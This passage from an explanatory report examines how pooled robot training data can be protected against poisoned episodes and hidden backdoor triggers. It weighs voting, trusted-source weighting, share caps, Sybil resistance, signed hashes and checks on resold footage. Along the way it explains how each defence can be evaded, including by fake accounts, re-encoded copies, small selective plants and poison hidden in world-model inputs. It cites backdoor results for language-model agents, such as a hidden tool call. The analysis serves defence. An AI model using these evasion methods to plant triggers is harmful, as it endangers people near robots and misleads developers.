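A guarantee of half the normal performance is weak for a robot that handles knives. The guarantee also shrinks as the number of poisoned episodes grows. In the simplest version of the calculation, $\varepsilon$ is proportional to that number. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.01 per episode, a contributor could halve the guaranteed reward with 69 poisoned episodes and reduce it almost to zero with 1,000. To protect against whole institutions, an organiser would have to limit the combined effect of all the episodes from each institution, which would require much more noise.

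### The cost of splitting a robot pool

Robot developers pool data because policies trained on a single source do worse. *OpenVLA* (2024) found that training its model on one dataset instead of the Open X-Embodiment mixture lowered the success rate by 30 percentage points. In a vote among 20 models, each trained on one institution's data, every model would face a similar loss, and weaker models also produce closer votes. If each model is right 70% of the time on a choice between two actions, the average vote is 14 to 6. At 60%, it is 12 to 8, and the vote can tolerate only one or two corrupted institutions.

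The parts would also be unequal in size. In the training mixture of *HiMoE-VLA* (2025), one contributed dataset makes up 23.9% of the data and another less than 0.1%. A model trained on the smallest dataset would get the same vote as one trained on the largest, although it would have learned far less.

Differences between robots may be a bigger obstacle. A model trained only on another institution's arm might be useless for controlling this one. If only three of the 20 institutions used the right kind of arm, even a unanimous vote would tolerate just one corrupted institution, and a 2-to-1 vote would tolerate none. An organiser could give each model more varied data by combining the 20 institutions into five parts, but even a 5-to-0 vote would then tolerate only two corrupted parts.

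The same differences arise in federated learning, where sites train a shared model without handing over their data. Pal, Roy and colleagues (2026) found in *FedDRMan* that averaging models from different sites can destroy what the models have learned. Their method combines only sites whose updates are compatible. It reached an average success rate of 80.7% on simulated tasks, 11.6 percentage points above the best alternative. Grouping similar institutions before a vote might help in the same way, but an attacker could then target a small group with few honest members.

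Two approaches could reduce the loss of data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models in a controlled pattern, which improves the guarantee somewhat. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (2022) trains a single policy on the whole dataset. At each update, it divides the data into small random batches and learns only from the batch with the median loss. If 1% of the steps are corrupted, each batch can contain up to 33 steps, and about 72% of batches that size will have no corrupted steps.

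Learning from the median batch might keep out a trigger, since batches with planted actions should have unusually large errors. It might equally keep out honest demonstrations of a rare task. The method guarantees only that the policy will be close to the expert's on average, so it could still be badly wrong in the few situations that contain a trigger.

### Weighting sources by comparison with trusted data

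Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, train on all the data but give each source a weight. They measure how far source $i$ differs from a small trusted dataset $T$ by looking for the model $h$ whose average loss differs most between the two:

$$d_i=\max_h\left|\text{loss}_i(h)-\text{loss}_T(h)\right|$$

They then choose weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1 and minimise

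$$\sum_i\alpha_i d_i+\lambda\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}}$$

where $m_i$ is the number of examples from source $i$. The first sum favours sources that resemble the trusted data. The second favours using many sources in proportion to their size, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

One experiment used 500 trusted images of animals and 59 other sources of 500 images each. Some of the sources were corrupted in one of six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the images. Each kind of corruption was tested on 85 yes-or-no questions about the animals, for 510 comparisons in total. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupted, the method was clearly better than training on everything in 468 comparisons, and clearly better than training on only the trusted images in 442. When every source was corrupted, it did as well as training on the trusted images alone.

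A small trusted dataset lets an organiser benefit from honest sources even when most sources are bad, a case in which methods based on a median fail. But the gain can be modest. On reviews of 957 products, this approach had an average error of 28.9%, compared with 30.1% using the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% using all the data.

All of these corruptions affected a source's data as a whole, and the method has much less power against a selectively malicious contributor. If 99% of a contributor's data matches the trusted set and 1% is planted, the difference in average loss is

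$$d_i\le 0.01\times\text{largest possible loss}$$

for any model. The contributor would keep almost all of their weight. An honest laboratory with an unfamiliar robot could differ far more and lose most of its weight.

*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) uses a similar comparison to make better use of imperfect robot data. It trains a classifier to tell each Open X-Embodiment dataset from the data for the target task. The result determines how much noise the training process adds to that dataset before learning from it, so poorly matched data can still teach the rough shape of a movement. This handles differences between laboratories, but a few planted episodes would barely affect the classifier.

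Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, asked how accurately anyone could learn from partly malicious sources, even with unlimited computing power. Imagine estimating how often people grasp a cup by its handle, rim or body. Each source supplies $k$ examples, a share $\epsilon$ of the sources are malicious, and the honest ones differ from the true frequencies by up to $\eta$. No method can reliably get the total error below

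$$2\eta+\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{2k}}$$

however many sources there are. With 5% malicious sources, 50 examples from each source and honest differences of 0.05, the limit is 0.105. Honest differences account for 0.1 of it and malice for only 0.005. More examples per source would reduce the malicious part further, because large honest samples vary less and leave an attacker less room to hide.

This is encouraging for average behaviour but not for triggers, because a total error of 0.005 is large enough for the estimate to be completely wrong about a situation that makes up 0.2% of the data. The most accurate method also has to consider every possible subset of outcomes, which would be $2^{256}$ subsets for the 256 bins of one robot action.

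If most sources are malicious, the data alone can't identify the right answer. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) describes a method that can either produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is nearly right, or use a few verified examples to settle on one. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), very few verified examples are enough to choose from the list, but earlier methods' lists were so inaccurate that the chosen answer was poor too.

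### Capping shares and leaving contributors out

The simplest limit is a cap on each contributor's share of the training data. Developers already adjust these shares for other reasons. *Octo* (2024), a robot policy trained on 25 datasets, weights them roughly by size, with small changes for balance and variety. A cap should work well against ordinary faults, since it stops one laboratory's habits or one supplier's many clothes-folding demonstrations from dominating the pool.

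It is much less reliable against a backdoor. A 1% cap sounds strict, but it would have allowed all three of Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes:

| Episodes in the pool | Episodes allowed by a 1% cap | Cap that would allow only two |
|---|---|---|
| 323 | 3 | 0.6% |
| 22,900 | 229 | 0.009% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0002% |

If a backdoor in a larger pool still needs about 1% of the episodes, a cap well below 1% would stop a lone attacker. If it needs only a fixed number, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, a percentage cap protects less as the pool grows, because it lets each contributor add more episodes. *SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered for language-model agents that learn to make a hidden call to a software tool. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up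 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. The critical number clearly depends on the model and the planted behaviour, so an organiser can't assume that a limit from another experiment is safe.

A limit of two episodes per contributor would leave a pool too small to be of much use. The 377 users behind MolmoAct2's community data could have supplied only 754 episodes, about 2% of what the developers used. Even two might be too many, because the DropVLA attack needed only one or two poisoned episodes in a small dataset. Separate caps for each task would not necessarily help either. The five poisoned episodes in Huang and colleagues' main test came from five different tasks, so each made up only 2% of its task's demonstrations.

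Organisers can also train a policy with and without a contributor's data and compare the success rates. Developers do this with whole groups of data to find out which are useful. *π0.5* (2025) tested leaving out data from other robots in homes, then data from other robots in laboratories, and performance fell significantly each time. Given enough rollouts, the same comparison should reveal a contributor whose data does more harm than good.

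For a hidden trigger, the two policies would differ only when the trigger was present. If the organiser trained 20 policies, each without the data from a different one of 20 institutions, a vote among them would work less well than a vote among policies trained on separate parts, because 19 of the 20 would have learned from the attacker's data. But if one policy disagreed with the other 19, that would be a useful warning and would point to the institution whose data it lacked. This idea is untested and would take 20 nearly full training runs. It would also fail if another institution supplied a copy of the same poisoned episodes.

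### One attacker with many accounts

Votes, weights and caps all assume that each account belongs to a different contributor. An attacker can break this assumption by opening many accounts, known as Sybil accounts, a problem that *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) traces to a 2002 paper by Douceur. In the 14-to-6 vote, the attacker would need nine new accounts to win if each account got its own model. If accounts shared 20 fixed parts and the attacker could predict the assignment, five accounts in the right parts would be enough. A secret assignment rule would raise that number to only eight or nine on average.

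Defences that crowdsourcing researchers have tested, such as Traganitis and Giannakis's method of giving suspected colluders a single vote between them, need many people to answer the same questions. They could therefore protect the review of episodes but not their collection. A calibration test for new contributors would barely slow an attacker down, because completing a five-minute test on nine accounts would take only 45 minutes.

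Another approach is to count accounts as one group when evidence connects them, such as a shared payment address or the same robot in the same room. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* describes a 2026 proposal of this kind for crediting training data. It also proves that the content of reports isn't always enough to determine whether they are independent. For example, two laboratories may honestly record nearly identical episodes with the same model of arm, and an attacker may alter copies of one recording until they look unrelated.

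In the experiments for *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026), a malicious robot with $k$ fake identities could count up to $k+1$ times in a group decision. The other robots, working in the same place, measured radio signals to decide whom to trust. An organiser who receives uploads over the internet has no such physical evidence. Real-name registration, which Maniformer requires, makes extra accounts more expensive, but an attacker could still pay other people to register.

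### Signatures, versions and hashes

Records of where data came from, known as *provenance*, make these limits enforceable. A *content hash* is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one pixel produces a different code. If a contributor signs the hash with a private cryptographic key, anyone can check that the holder of that key approved exactly this file. The signature stops others from altering the episode unnoticed and ties it to an account, but it doesn't show whether the episode is poisoned. Developers should also train on a fixed version of each dataset, so that a contributor can't pass the review and then replace the files.

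Hugging Face's Hub keeps datasets in version-controlled repositories, so a developer can specify the exact version to train on. Anyone with an account can publish a dataset, and contributors can sign their changes but don't have to. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found no licence file in 96.5% of 3,338 datasets and no descriptive README file in 34.7%. Only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on the Hub listed their training datasets in the metadata, so if someone found a poisoned dataset, it would be hard to work out which policies had been trained on it.

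The developers of robot policies haven't filled this gap. None of the criteria Shukor and colleagues list for choosing SmolVLA's community datasets concerns the contributor's identity. Trust in the institutional pools rests mainly on knowing the laboratories, although DROID's collector identifiers also link episodes to individual people. *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (2026) reports no known earlier studies of how to model provenance for robot data.

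Some projects keep better records. *RoboJev* (2026), which presents a model for judging whether robots succeed, publishes the hash, source dataset and episode number of every frame in its figures. But its developers say they can't fully document the licences of their training data and that some community sources are no longer available in the same form.

### Copied and resold recordings

Duplicate recordings can defeat a vote without any fake accounts. In October 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised an investigation by the business magazine *Caijing* into the resale of robot training data (*机器人训练数据被曝反复转卖，来源不明数据低至每小时3元*). Some collection teams strapped two phones together, one to record the customer's order and the other to make a copy to keep. Others placed an extra camera beside the customer's device. Contracts usually forbid resale, but a data supplier told the magazine that the ban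 was hard to enforce because work passes through several layers of subcontractors, any of whom can keep a copy and sell it repeatedly.

According to the same supplier, ordinary single-camera footage sells for 15 to 20 yuan an hour, and footage of unknown origin for as little as 3 to 5 yuan. The 3 to 5 yuan price is less than the collectors' wages alone, so he believes most of that footage doesn't come from normal collection. These prices come from one supplier and cover different kinds of data and delivery terms.

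If five institutions unknowingly bought the same poisoned footage, it would enter five parts of the pool and could overturn the 14-to-6 vote, even though all 20 institutions were honest. To prevent this, the organiser would first have to find the copies, then put every institution that holds one into the same part.

Some robot manufacturers now check footage against their existing data before they buy it. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a set of 4,500 simulated demonstrations, also includes a check for duplicate recordings. Comparing file hashes finds only exact copies. Compressing a video again changes its hash, and a second phone recording the same movement from a slightly different angle produces a file with a different hash. To find such copies, software would have to compare the movements themselves, which would also flag some honest repetitions of the same task.

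Synthetic data creates a similar problem. Some developers use a *world model*, which predicts how a scene will change, to generate extra training episodes from real ones. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) hid poison in safe-looking recordings that became dangerous only after a world model generated new episodes from them. They planted a complete backdoor in a policy trained by reinforcement learning and showed in principle that the attack could work on a VLA. Generated episodes should therefore stay in the same part as the recordings they came from. This separation is impossible if the world model itself learned from the whole pool.

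### Dishonest institutions and dishonest operators

An organiser also has to decide whether a "contributor" is an institution or a person. DROID's 50 collectors worked at 13 institutions. If the organiser trained one model per collector, a dishonest collector would control one vote in 50, but a malicious institution would control almost four on average, and more if it invented collectors. Training one model per institution would limit each institution to one vote in 13, and a unanimous vote would still hold if six institutions were corrupted. Dividing the data by institution is safer when the organiser can't verify who the collectors are.

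Personal identifiers still help when an institution is honest. The institution can give each operator a separate signing key, have a colleague review a sample of their episodes, and compare the uploaded commands with the robot's own logs. If one operator is dishonest, the organiser can remove that person's episodes and keep the rest. A malicious institution could fake the logs, reviews and signatures, so once the organiser has good evidence against the institution itself, the only safe choice is to remove everything it supplied.
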